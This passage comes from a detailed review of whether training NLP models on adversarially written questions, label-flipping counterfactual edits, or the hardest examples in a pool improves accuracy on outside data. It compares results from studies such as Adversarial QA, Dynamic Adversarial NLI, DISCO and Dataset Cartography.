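| Earlier questions that fooled BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
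| Earlier questions that fooled BiDAF, an older model | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| DROP (often needs arithmetic or counting) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Average of the 12 outside datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Models trained on questions that fooled BERT score 6 to 10 points higher on the earlier adversarial tests than models trained on ordinary questions. On the 12 outside datasets, they score 6 points lower on average and do better only on DROP. DROP's writers also had to fool a model, so it is hardly a neutral test. In samples of 100 questions from the trial, questions written to fool BERT also needed numerical reasoning more often than ordinary ones.

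Results on the 12 datasets were similar for the other two models. Across all three models, training on questions that had fooled BERT did worse than ordinary training in 34 of 36 comparisons. Its advantage on the earlier adversarial tests was less consistent. It was large for RoBERTa, but BERT and ELECTRA gained only 1 or 2 points on the two harder tests and lost 3 to 5 points on the easiest test.

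Now consider the accuracy gap on NewsQA. If each model's own test is the reference, as is usual, the gaps are

trained on questions that fooled BERT: 49.2 − 33.8 = 15.4 points

trained on ordinary questions: 74.4 − 44.0 = 30.4 points

The gap halves, but the model with the smaller gap answers 10 fewer questions correctly out of every 100. Its score on its own test is 25 points lower because that test consists entirely of questions that BERT got wrong. This is a real example of the problem with comparing gaps described earlier.

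Developers rarely throw away their old data, so Kaushik and colleagues also added each new set to 23,100 existing questions. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the 12 datasets when trained on the existing questions alone. Adding the ordinary questions raised the average to 47.7%, and adding the random questions from the adversarial writers raised it to 47.0%. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered it to 42.2%.

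### Why success at fooling made the questions worse

The same people wrote the questions in both adversarial columns under the same incentives, but models trained on the random questions did better on all 12 outside datasets and even on two of the three earlier adversarial tests. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that trying to fool a model may affect the data more than succeeding does.

One likely reason is that selection changed the mix of questions. BERT was apparently good at questions about people and dates, so fewer of these were kept. Questions starting with "who" or "when" made up about 33% of the ordinary development set, 25% of the random adversarial set and 18% of the set that fooled BERT. A model trained on the last set has fewer examples of questions that are common elsewhere.

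Keeping only the questions that fool a model also raises the share with wrong recorded answers. In a made-up example, suppose 5 of every 100 questions have a wrong recorded answer. BERT will appear to fail on nearly all of those, and perhaps on 25 of the other 95. About 5 of the 30 questions that seem to have fooled it, or 17%, then have wrong answers, compared with 5% in a random sample. Label checks reduce the problem but can't remove it when they cover only a fifth of the data. In *Beat the AI*, other people could reproduce the recorded answers to 88% of the questions that fooled the weakest model, but only 83% of those that fooled the strongest. Some of that difference may be because the questions were harder for people too.

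A third possibility is that fooling a model depends partly on luck. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with new random seeds, it correctly answered about 19% of the test questions that the first copy had failed. The first copy probably failed those questions because of chance in its training run rather than a general weakness.

The strength of the model that writers try to fool also matters. Bartolo and colleagues had writers fool BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa in turn, keeping 10,000 training questions for each. They trained RoBERTa on each set and on 10,000 ordinary questions about the same passages from SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset. The scores are word-overlap F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the recorded one.

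| Trained on | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 |
| Questions that fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 |
| Questions that fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 |

Natural Questions is the most useful test, since nobody wrote its questions to fool a model. Training on questions that fooled the weak BiDAF model raised RoBERTa's score there by 4 points, but training on questions that fooled RoBERTa lowered it by 1. Questions that fool a stronger model seem to be less like ordinary questions. The researchers chose the training settings using held-out examples from Natural Questions and DROP, so these two tests are not fully independent, though every training set had the same advantage.

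### A more favourable trial, and questions from a language model

A later trial seems to contradict the results of Kaushik and colleagues. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) also studied question answering and assigned workers at random. They collected 2,000 valid questions from workers trying to fool a model and 2,000 from workers without a model to fool, then trained ELECTRA on each set. On the same collection of outside datasets, the model trained on adversarial questions scored an F1 of 58.8, and the one trained on ordinary questions scored 52.0. On SQuAD they were nearly equal, at 85.0 and 85.7.

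This is a gain of almost 7 points on outside data, but only 1.86% of the questions, or about 37 of the 2,000, fooled the model. The model was very strong, and writers could submit questions that didn't fool it, though they received a bonus for those that did. The training set therefore resembles the random adversarial set in the earlier trial far more than the set that fooled BERT. Both trials fit the idea that trying to fool a model can produce useful questions, while keeping only the successful ones leaves a worse mix of questions for training.

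The results still differ on how useful the attempts are. Kaushik and colleagues found the random adversarial set slightly worse than ordinary questions, while *Models in the Loop* found a similar kind of set much better. The amount of data may explain the difference. *Models in the Loop* used less than a fifth as many questions, and its researchers think the greater variety of adversarial questions matters most when data is scarce. With so few questions, the result also depends more on which ones were sampled, so I would want to see the 7-point gain repeated before relying on it.

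The same trial had 15 other adversarial arrangements in which a language model suggested questions that the writer could accept, edit or ignore. In some of them, writers fooled the model five times as often as without suggestions. None of the 15 scored above the 58.8 from unaided writing. Among all 16 arrangements, the three with the lowest fooling rates had the three highest scores on the outside datasets. A high fooling rate is therefore a poor guide to the value of the data outside the hardest adversarial tests, where the suggestions did help.

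A language model can also write the questions. An early example, *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), trained the language model BART on 10,000 ordinary questions and the human-written questions from *Beat the AI*. Another model proposed possible answers for each passage, and BART wrote a question for each answer. Other models then filtered the questions or corrected their answers. Adding the results to the human-written training data improved performance on 9 of the 12 outside datasets. People who tried to fool the resulting model succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for the model trained without the generated questions.

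The main comparison is between a model trained with the generated questions and one trained without them, so it can't separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of more questions. A model trained only on generated questions scored 21 F1 points lower on questions that had fooled BERT than one trained on the human-written data. In samples of 30, 93% of the generator's questions were valid when it had learned from both ordinary and adversarial examples, compared with 77% when it had learned only from adversarial ones.

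### Twenty rounds instead of one

The trial by Kaushik and colleagues had a single round, in which the model never improved. Repeated rounds could in principle do better, because once the model has learned from one kind of mistake, the writers have to find another, so the data should gradually cover more of the task. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this with 20 rounds of natural language inference in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*.

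Collecting 20 large rounds would have been too slow and expensive, so they used only ten premises, each a paragraph from an old book. One was about Michael Faraday's family and another about experiments on yellow fever. The workers wrote hypotheses that either followed from the paragraph or didn't, using one of three methods:

- **No model.** The workers simply wrote hypotheses.
- **Static model.** They tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout.
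- **Dynamic model.** They tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round.

Each method produced 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 in total. At least three other workers labelled each one without seeing the writer's label, and the researchers dropped any on which people disagreed. This left 7,684 hypotheses from the first method, 7,102 from the second and 6,911 from the third. The researchers kept valid hypotheses whether or not they had fooled the model, so the dynamic set did not undergo the harsh selection that hurt the BERT-fooling questions.

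For the main test, three of the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 new examples without a model. Checks by crowd workers removed 21. The model trained on ordinary data was more accurate for the first four rounds, but its gains soon levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the dynamic data reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. People averaged 93.2%.

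The early lead for ordinary data fits the theory of example selection described earlier, in which hard examples help only once there are enough of them. It fits less well with the suggestion in *Models in the Loop* that adversarial data helps most when data is scarce. The tasks and tests differ too much to say which is right in general.

Wallace and colleagues also found differences in the hypotheses. The dynamic ones were longer, averaging 12.1 words instead of 10.1, and used a wider range of word pairs. Their labels were also harder to predict from shortcuts. A model that saw only the hypothesis, not the premise, guessed the label correctly for 69.7% of the dynamic examples and 75.4% of the ordinary ones. One worker without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret. In the last round, a worker facing the dynamic model wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts, so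 the reader has to count relatives.

However, the expert test uses the same ten paragraphs as the training data, and by the end the model had been trained on roughly 700 hypotheses about each of them. The test examples differ from the training examples in who wrote them and how, but not in subject matter.

The advantage disappeared on tests with other premises. Wallace and colleagues tested the models on HANS, a challenge test on which the word-overlap shortcut fails, and on the part of MNLI whose genres don't appear in its training set. All three models were about as accurate on these tests as the starting model, which had seen none of the new data. Ten paragraphs may be too few to teach anything general, so 20 rounds on thousands of paragraphs might still help. But the 26% figure is weak evidence of how harder training data affects accuracy on text from a new source.

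The dynamic data also helped a different model, ALBERT, though less than it helped RoBERTa. ALBERT reached 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with static data and 85.8% with dynamic data, making 16% fewer errors with dynamic data than with ordinary data. Part of RoBERTa's larger gain may have come from examples aimed at its own weaknesses. Each dynamic example also cost about twice as much. Wallace and colleagues consider the examples worth the price because, once the benefit of ordinary data had levelled off, a few dynamic examples were more useful than many ordinary ones.

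### Four rounds of hate speech

Hate speech detection suits this method because people who post hate speech already try to get past filters. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained 20 annotators to write entries that would fool a classifier. The first classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on 11 public datasets with 468,928 entries in total. Over four rounds, the annotators produced 41,255 new entries, of which 54% were hateful. In later rounds, they drew on posts from real hateful forums but changed them substantially.

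Half of the entries in rounds 2 to 4 were edits that flipped the label, such as replacing a minority group with "the local council" as the target of a complaint. The annotators made these edits without seeing the model's answers. The dataset therefore combines two kinds of harder data, and its results can't be attributed solely to the examples written to fool the model.

The first classifier misclassified 54.7% of the entries that annotators gave it, and the fourth misclassified 27.7%, even though the annotators had become more skilled. The main outside test was *HateCheck*, the set of short cases described earlier. Accuracy on it rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the fourth, while the best of four existing systems scored 77%.

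The 35-point rise is impressive, but it started from a very low score. Because 69% of the cases in *HateCheck* are hateful, a classifier that called everything hateful would score 69%. The test also isn't fully independent. In the second round, Vidgen and colleagues gave the annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, many of them similar to those *HateCheck* targets. The researchers found 21 entries that matched *HateCheck* cases apart from capital letters and punctuation, and they warn of this overlap.

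The second classifier trained only on the public datasets and the first round, which came before the annotators received the list. It was right on 91% of the hateful cases and 67% of the others, or about 84% overall, so roughly 24 of the 35 points were gained before the list could have had any effect. The second classifier did worse than the first on the non-hateful cases, so some of this early gain came from labelling more cases "hateful". The fourth was much more balanced, with 95% on hateful cases and 93% on the others.

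The study lacks a comparison group of another 41,255 entries written with the same training, definitions and checks but no model to fool. The public datasets mixed different definitions of hate and toxicity, while the new entries followed a single definition close to the one in *HateCheck*. Better agreement about the labels could explain a good part of the improvement. The study also did not test the classifiers on posts collected directly from a platform, where the proportions of hateful and harmless text would be very different.

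The newest examples were not always the best training data. Vidgen and colleagues trained separate classifiers on single rounds and tested them on entries from round 4. The classifier trained on round 4 had a macro F1 of 69.6, compared with 74.9 for round 2 and 73.2 for round 3, although the three rounds were almost the same size. Annotators' agreement on labels for the original entries also fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Less reliable labels may be one reason the round 4 classifier scored lower, even on entries from its own round.

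## Training on small edits that flip the label

Other studies tested label-flipping edits on their own, which the hate speech project did not, and got mixed results. Training on edited film reviews made sentiment classifiers more accurate on reviews and tweets from other sources, but training on human-written edits of natural language inference (NLI) examples worked no better than training on the same number of ordinary examples.

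### A changed word and a changed label

A film reviewer wrote that the world of Atlantis "is fantastic". To help turn the review negative, a crowd worker changed this to "is supposed to be fantastic". In an NLI example, the premise described an elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair, and the hypothesis was that there is an elderly woman in a crowd. Replacing "woman" with "person" in the premise changes the label from entailment to neutral, because the person could be a man. The developer trains the classifier on both versions, which it can tell apart only by the edited words.

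Both examples come from the edited datasets of Kaushik and colleagues, who paid workers $0.65 per edit. The sentiment training set has 1,707 IMDb film reviews and one edit of each. The NLI set has 1,666 SNLI pairs and four edits of each. Two edits change the hypothesis and two change the premise, so every pair has edited versions for each of the other two labels.

For sentiment, they compared the edited set with an equally large set of unedited reviews. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

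| Test | 1,707 reviews and their edits | 3,400 unedited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 88.5 | 90.2 |
| Edited IMDb reviews | 95.1 | 86.1 |
| Amazon product reviews | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| Twitter | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| Yelp | 89.4 | 85.3 |

The accuracy gap between IMDb and Amazon fell from 10.2 points to 3.4, mostly because accuracy on Amazon rose by 5.1 points. Accuracy on IMDb fell by 1.7 points. Across five kinds of classifier and three outside tests, training on the edited set gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. Some simpler models gained far more than BERT. For example, the accuracy of a Naive Bayes classifier, which treats a review as a collection of separate words, rose from 66.9% to 82.6% on Amazon. Words such as "horror" and "romantic" had helped linear models predict the sentiment of film reviews. Editors had no reason to change these words, so they no longer predicted sentiment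 in the combined data.

These outside scores are for models trained on small datasets. With 19,000 unedited reviews, BERT reached 93.2% on IMDb, much higher than either score in the table, and film reviews that already have star ratings are much cheaper to collect than edits. Adding the 1,707 edits to those 19,000 reviews left the IMDb score unchanged and raised accuracy on edited reviews from 88.3% to 93.9%. Neither figure measures whether the edits would still help on Amazon or Twitter with this larger training set.

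The NLI results also looked favourable. With 8,300 training examples in each set, BERT scored 67.1% on edited pairs after training on edits and 55.4% after training on ordinary SNLI. On the ordinary SNLI test, training on edits gave the lower score, 73.5% against 77.8%. But the experiment did not test BERT on any data from outside SNLI and its edits.

### The same number of NLI examples, tested on another source

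In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on 1,700 SNLI examples plus their edited versions (8,300 examples in total), on the 1,700 originals alone, and on random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. They measured each model's accuracy on MNLI.

The edited set did better than the 1,700 originals alone but no better than 8,300 ordinary examples, which controlled for size. The edits therefore helped because they were extra data, and ordinary extra data helped at least as much. One likely reason is that edits of the same sentence repeat much of its wording. The ordinary sample contained 60,200 different four-word sequences, compared with 42,500 in the edited set and 21,500 in the originals alone.

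In a similar comparison by Joshi and He, RoBERTa averaged 70.0% on MNLI after training on the edited data and 73.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary SNLI. BERT averaged 60.2% and 59.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Joshi and He suggest that a model with better pretraining can already learn from the rare informative examples in ordinary data, so the edits add less.

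Training on the edits made models less accurate on negation. One challenge test appends "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which adds a negation word without changing the correct label. Huang and colleagues found that RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on the edited set than after training on the 1,700 originals alone. Joshi and He measured accuracy of 49.6% with edits and 57.5% with ordinary data. The likely cause is that the edits made contradictions even more common among hypotheses with a negation word, the shift described in the theory section.

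Size can't explain why the sentiment result was better, since that comparison also used equally large sets. Differences between the texts may be part of the reason. A film review contains many details about plot and cast that are unrelated to the verdict, so pairing it with an edited version removes many possible shortcuts. An NLI hypothesis is often under ten words long, and most of those words could matter to the label.

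### What if edits are cheaper?

On the same budget, edits could still work better than new examples if several edits cost as little as one new example. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) studied this trade-off for yes/no question answering, which is a different task. Workers changed up to four words of a question about a paragraph so that the answer flipped. They had to keep trying until RoBERTa had low confidence in the right answer, so these edits are partly adversarial.

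If a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs r, a group of c questions (one original and its edits) costs

1 + (c − 1) · r

Suppose the budget is 1,500 units, a new question costs 1 unit, and an edit costs a third as much (r = 1/3). A group of one new question and three edits then costs 2 units, so the developer can buy either 750 groups, which contain 3,000 questions, or 1,500 new questions. Khashabi and colleagues found that, at roughly this price, models trained on the edited data did about 5% better on MultiRC, a dataset from another source, and about 10% better on edits written by experts. The advantage appeared when an edit cost no more than 60% as much as a new question.

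The benefit of training on edits mostly disappeared when an edit cost as much as a new question. With 3,700 questions in every training set, the number of edits per original made no difference on two of the three tests. Khashabi and colleagues present this as evidence that edits are as informative as new questions, which is good news for someone who can't get new ones. But it also means that the gains when edits were cheaper came mainly from having more questions.

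Another of their comparisons favors edited data. RoBERTa scored 76.5% on MultiRC after training on about 9,700 questions from the edited dataset, and 70.3% after training on about 9,400 from the original dataset. That test has only 260 questions, so each score has a margin of error of more than 5 points. Joshi and He used a subset of MultiRC and measured F1 instead of accuracy. They found that training on edited questions worked about as well as training on ordinary ones when the training sets were small, and worse when they were larger.

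Whether editing an example is cheaper than writing a new one depends on the task. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and estimated that a typical new one cost $0.60. For NLI, Joshi and He cite a study that found the two cost about the same. Workers in the original NLI experiment took roughly 4 minutes per edit.

### Learning one kind of edit

Joshi and He also tested whether training on one kind of edit helps on other kinds. They sorted the NLI edits with simple grammatical rules. A "word" edit replaces a few words with others of the same part of speech, such as "swimming" with "running". An "insertion" only adds words, and a "phrase" edit replaces a short phrase, such as "saw" with "had just met". Each training set had 700 originals and 700 edits of one kind, and the comparison set had 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on each kind of edit,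 in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Trained on | Word | Insertion | Phrase | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word edits raises accuracy on word edits by 4.5 points and lowers it on all five other kinds. Training on insertions raises accuracy on insertions and deletions but lowers it by 14 points on negation. Phrase edits transfer best, probably because replacing a phrase can also change a word, a number or an action. Even so, training on them gives slightly lower accuracy on phrase edits than training on ordinary data does.

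This is roughly what Joshi and He's linear model predicts for edits that change only some of the real features. A wider mix of edits should therefore help. Joshi and He started with insertions and added one kind of edit at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the mix widened, and the edited set with every kind of edit beat ordinary SNLI.

That advantage lasted only up to about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, accuracy from training on edits levelled off, and ordinary data was better. The workers were probably repeating the same sorts of change, while new SNLI examples kept adding new material.

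### More varied edits from GPT-3

If repetition is the problem, a language model with better prompts might solve it. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) search millions of sentences for ones that resemble the original but have a different label. They then give GPT-3 the original and some words from the search results, and ask for a small edit. For example, when the hypothesis was that someone's taxes are $135, GPT-3 inserted "not" without the search results, but with them it changed the amount to "probably over $135".

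Dixit and colleagues added 1,700 edits to the IMDb training data, increasing its size by about 7%, and tested a DeBERTa model. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.8% on the single sentences of SST-2, by 2 points on Yelp, and by almost 3 points on tweets. With the same number of human edits, SST-2 accuracy was 88.2%. Accuracy improved even though 41% of a sample of the film-review edits had the wrong label.

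Every method added the same number of examples, so the gains technically hold at equal size. But in the control, adding 1,700 ordinary Amazon film reviews lowered SST-2 accuracy by 11 points, to 73.2%, and it is hard to see why a few more film reviews would do that. It is safer to compare CORE with the original training set. CORE's gain over that set is 6 points, and the small increase in size can't explain much of it.

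The edits may not explain the gain in accuracy. When Dixit and colleagues added the search results to the training data unedited, SST-2 accuracy rose to 88.3%, about the same as with human edits. Those results were single sentences of the opposite sentiment, often about a different film, so the gain may have come mainly from training on short texts. On human-edited film reviews, however, the unedited search results lowered accuracy by 3 points, while human edits raised it by 5. For NLI, CORE's gains on outside data were small. It raised accuracy on SNLI by half a point, compared with 1 point for the same number of examples from WANLI, a dataset that GPT-3 wrote and people checked.

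Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, worked on a larger scale. They removed one phrase from an SNLI premise and asked GPT-3 to fill the blank so that the hypothesis got a new label. A stronger NLI model, the teacher, then scored each result by

p(new label | edited pair) − p(new label | original pair)

and Chen and colleagues kept those with a large increase. In a sample, 83% had the intended label, about the same as for human edits. They trained RoBERTa-large and tested it on two difficult subsets of MNLI and on QNLI, which comes from question-answering data.

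| Training data | Examples | MNLI-hard, matched | MNLI-hard, mismatched | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI sample | 100,000 | 78.0 | 79.1 | 73.4 |
| SNLI sample and human edits | 108,330 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 72.8 |
| SNLI sample and DISCO | 165,418 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| DISCO alone | 75,000 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 64.5 |

Adding DISCO raises all three scores. It also makes the training set 65% larger, but the last two rows show that the added size doesn't explain the improvement. Training on DISCO alone beats training on the larger SNLI sample on every test. It also beats training on all of SNLI, which has seven times as many examples. This is the best evidence that training on edits can improve NLI on outside data.

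The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of flipping labels. Chen and colleagues chose originals that were ambiguous to a model, which also makes the data harder. Filtering the edits with the teacher also adds some of the teacher's information to the training data. A fairer control would be 75,000 equally ambiguous examples with new phrases from GPT-3 that leave the label unchanged, filtered by the same teacher.

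The edits may not need to be minimal. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model rewrite film reviews more freely and found that in some settings these rewrites were better training data than careful human edits.

### Newer models, older controls

Language models have since made edits very cheap, so cost is less of an obstacle. But the newer studies mostly don't settle whether edits help more than the same amount of ordinary data. *Truth or Twist?* (2025), for example, compares BERT trained on 500 examples and their edits with BERT trained on the same 500 alone, in order to judge how well models label edits. Huang and colleagues had already shown that edits can improve accuracy in that comparison simply by adding data.

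Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) make a more useful comparison in *SALAD*. They trained RoBERTa-large on the original film reviews alone, on the reviews plus human edits, and on the reviews plus copies with words randomly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced but the label kept. Their method uses edits from GPT-4o-mini and a loss that pushes apart the model's representations of an original and its edit. The table gives percentage accuracy on outside tests.

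| Training data | Yelp | SST-2 | Food reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 94.9 | 79.4 | 95.2 | 73.0 |
| With human edits | 92.2 | 88.7 | 94.3 | 80.7 |
| With random word changes | 95.3 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 81.2 |
| SALAD | 95.0 | 92.7 | 95.6 | 85.4 |

Training on human edits raises accuracy a lot on SST-2 and tweets but lowers it slightly on the other two tests. Random word changes, which leave the labels unchanged, give higher accuracy than human edits on all four. SALAD does better still on three of the four, though its new loss may contribute as much to the gain as its edits.

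In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) used GPT-5-mini to edit SNLI premises while keeping the hypotheses the same. The edits targeted phrases such as "nobody is", which appeared only in contradictions in the original data but in contradictions half the time in the edited test. After further training on the edits and their originals, a small ELECTRA model got both versions right in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 84.1%, but only to 88.4% when half of the training data was a fresh sample of ordinary SNLI, so mixing in ordinary data is worth doing. However, the same procedure produced the training and test edits, and the study has no test from another source.

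Results in other languages vary by task. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), training on edits from language models generally improved topic classification on human-edited texts but made English NLI worse. Training on edits in several languages together improved NLI in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. *Macro* (2026) reports that training on edits generated with a plain prompt lowered accuracy on the original tests of two classification datasets by 0.8% and 2.2%, while edits from a model trained to write them raised accuracy on both.

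Better checks on the edits might help, particularly for texts with several targets. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, reject an edit unless it flips the sentiment towards the chosen target and leaves the sentiment towards the others unchanged. They also reject contradictions, such as a trackpad that is "poor and smooth". But a classifier decides whether the sentiment has flipped, so the filter can discard a correct edit that the classifier mislabels. People trying to fool a model would most want to keep those edits.

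For sentiment, training on edits can raise accuracy on outside data by several points when the original training set is small or its texts are unlike the test texts, but simpler kinds of extra data may do the same. For NLI, human edits have no clear advantage over ordinary examples. DISCO's gain is larger, but a control is still needed to separate the effect of the flipped labels from the effects of the choice of examples and the teacher model.

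### What a pair of texts can test

An original text and its edited version share a topic, a source and nearly all their words, so if a classifier gives both the same label, the developer knows exactly which change it missed. The similarity also makes the pair a poor test of anything else, because an edited film review doesn't include the new subjects, new styles and sometimes new labelling rules that come with a new platform.

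In Bae and colleagues' experiments on detecting sexism, training on human edits raised accuracy much more on edited sentences than on tweets from another dataset. Workers had edited sexist sentences to make them harmless. RoBERTa-large labelled 49.2% of these harmless versions correctly when trained without edits and 91.8% when trained with them, while its accuracy on the original test fell by less than 1 point. The classifier had learned to detect what the editors changed. On the tweets, its accuracy rose from 81.0% to 83.1%.

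## Choosing the hardest examples from an existing pool

Writing or editing examples takes time and money, and a developer with half a million labelled texts may not need new ones. The developer can instead train on the texts in that pool that are hardest for a model. In the most careful trial for NLI, this raised accuracy on difficult outside tests by about 1 point. A persistent problem is that many of the hardest examples are hard only because they are mislabelled.

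### Four ways to rank a pool

One rule selects the examples about which a classifier is least certain. The developer trains a classifier on part of the data, runs it over the rest, and calculates the entropy of its output for each text x:

H(x) = −Σ_c p(c|x) · ln p(c|x)

Here p(c|x) is the probability the classifier assigns to label c. With the three NLI labels, entropy ranges from 0, when one label gets all the probability, to ln 3 (about 1.10), when all three get equal probability. The developer keeps the examples with the highest entropy.

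Another rule keeps the examples that the classifier gets wrong. These invented outputs for three sentence pairs with the recorded label "neutral" show how the two rules can keep different examples.

| Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Entropy | High entropy? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.86 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.86 | Yes | No |
| 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | No | Yes |

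If a good classifier gives a sentence pair a 96% probability of "entailment" but the recorded label is "neutral", the label may well be wrong. Selecting the examples with the highest error would include this pair, but selecting those with the highest entropy would leave it out, because entropy doesn't depend on the recorded label and is low when the classifier is this confident.

A developer can also show each text and its label to a large language model, ask for a difficulty score from 1 to 10, and keep the examples with the highest scores. This works even when the company that runs the model doesn't release the model's probabilities.

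The remaining rule looks at how a classifier's output changes during training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability of the correct label (that is, the recorded one) after each of E passes through the training data. They then calculate the mean and the standard deviation for each example:

μ_i = (1/E) Σ_e p_e(y_i|x_i)

σ_i = √[ (1/E) Σ_e (p_e(y_i|x_i) − μ_i)² ]

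"Dataset Cartography" calls the mean "confidence" and the standard deviation "variability", and maps the dataset with these two values as coordinates. Three invented examples show the map's main regions.

| Probability of the recorded label after passes 1 to 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | Ambiguous |
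| 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Hard to learn |

Most examples in the mapped datasets are easy to learn. "Ambiguous" here describes the model's behaviour, so an ambiguous example may be clear to a person.

### Ambiguous examples and repeated errors

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on different thirds of SNLI and of MNLI. For shifted test data, they used NLI Diagnostics, a separate collection of sentence pairs grouped by linguistic category. The table gives accuracy in percent.

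| Training data | SNLI-trained, on SNLI | SNLI-trained, on Diagnostics | MNLI-trained, on MNLI | MNLI-trained, on Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 92.0 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 65.0 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 | 89.8 | 64.6 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 91.8 | 62.0 | 89.5 | 65.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 92.2 | 63.5 | 90.1 | 66.9 |

Models trained on the ambiguous third score 3.1 and 2.3 points higher on the outside test than models trained on a random third, and nearly 2 points higher both times than models trained on the full dataset. The gap between in-distribution and outside accuracy narrows because outside accuracy rises, while in-distribution accuracy hardly changes. The scores are the best of three runs, not averages, which makes differences of this size less certain. The method doesn't save any computing the first time, because the developer has to train on the full dataset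 to find the ambiguous examples.

The method fails when the developer keeps too few examples. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on smaller and smaller shares of the 40,000 examples in WinoGrande, where the task is to choose which of two options fills a blank in a sentence. With the most ambiguous 17% or less, RoBERTa did no better than guessing, though it could learn from random subsets of most of these sizes. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples allowed the model to learn, but its accuracy on outside test data was no better than with a random subset. This roughly matches the theory of example selection, which predicts that hard examples help only when data is abundant.

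The hard-to-learn region contains many labelling mistakes. To find them, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, retrained the model, and fitted a simple detector that uses only the mean probability. They built a similar detector for SNLI, which flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 examples. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample of 100 without seeing the recorded labels. They judged 76% of the flagged examples in the sample to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others.

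Creanga and Dinu (2024), in *Automated Text Identification Using CNN and Training Dynamics*, applied cartography to detecting machine-written text. The training data came from three domains and the test data from two others. Training on all the data gave an F1 of 62, and training on 45% of the ambiguous examples gave 66. This 4-point gain is probably too high, because Creanga and Dinu tried four subset sizes and used the test data to pick the best one. Training on hard-to-learn examples alone failed completely.

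Instead of discarding examples, a developer can keep them all and repeat the ones that the model gets wrong. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a first model briefly, collect its errors on the training data, and then train a second model with the loss

λ · (sum of losses on those errors) + (sum of losses on all other examples)

This is the remedy that worked in the two-cue example. Liu and colleagues grouped the MNLI test examples by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. Accuracy on the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.4% to 69.3%, while average accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

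These groups come from the same datasets as the training data, so the results measure performance under a changed correlation, not on text from a new source. Selecting errors is also an imprecise way to find worst-group examples. On MNLI, only 2.2% of the errors belonged to the worst group, compared with 1.0% of the training data. On CivilComments, balancing the two labels gave about as high a worst-group score as the best method in the comparison, which suggests that the rarer toxic comments may just have needed more weight. Choosing λ requires a validation set with the groups marked, so the developer must already know the shortcut.

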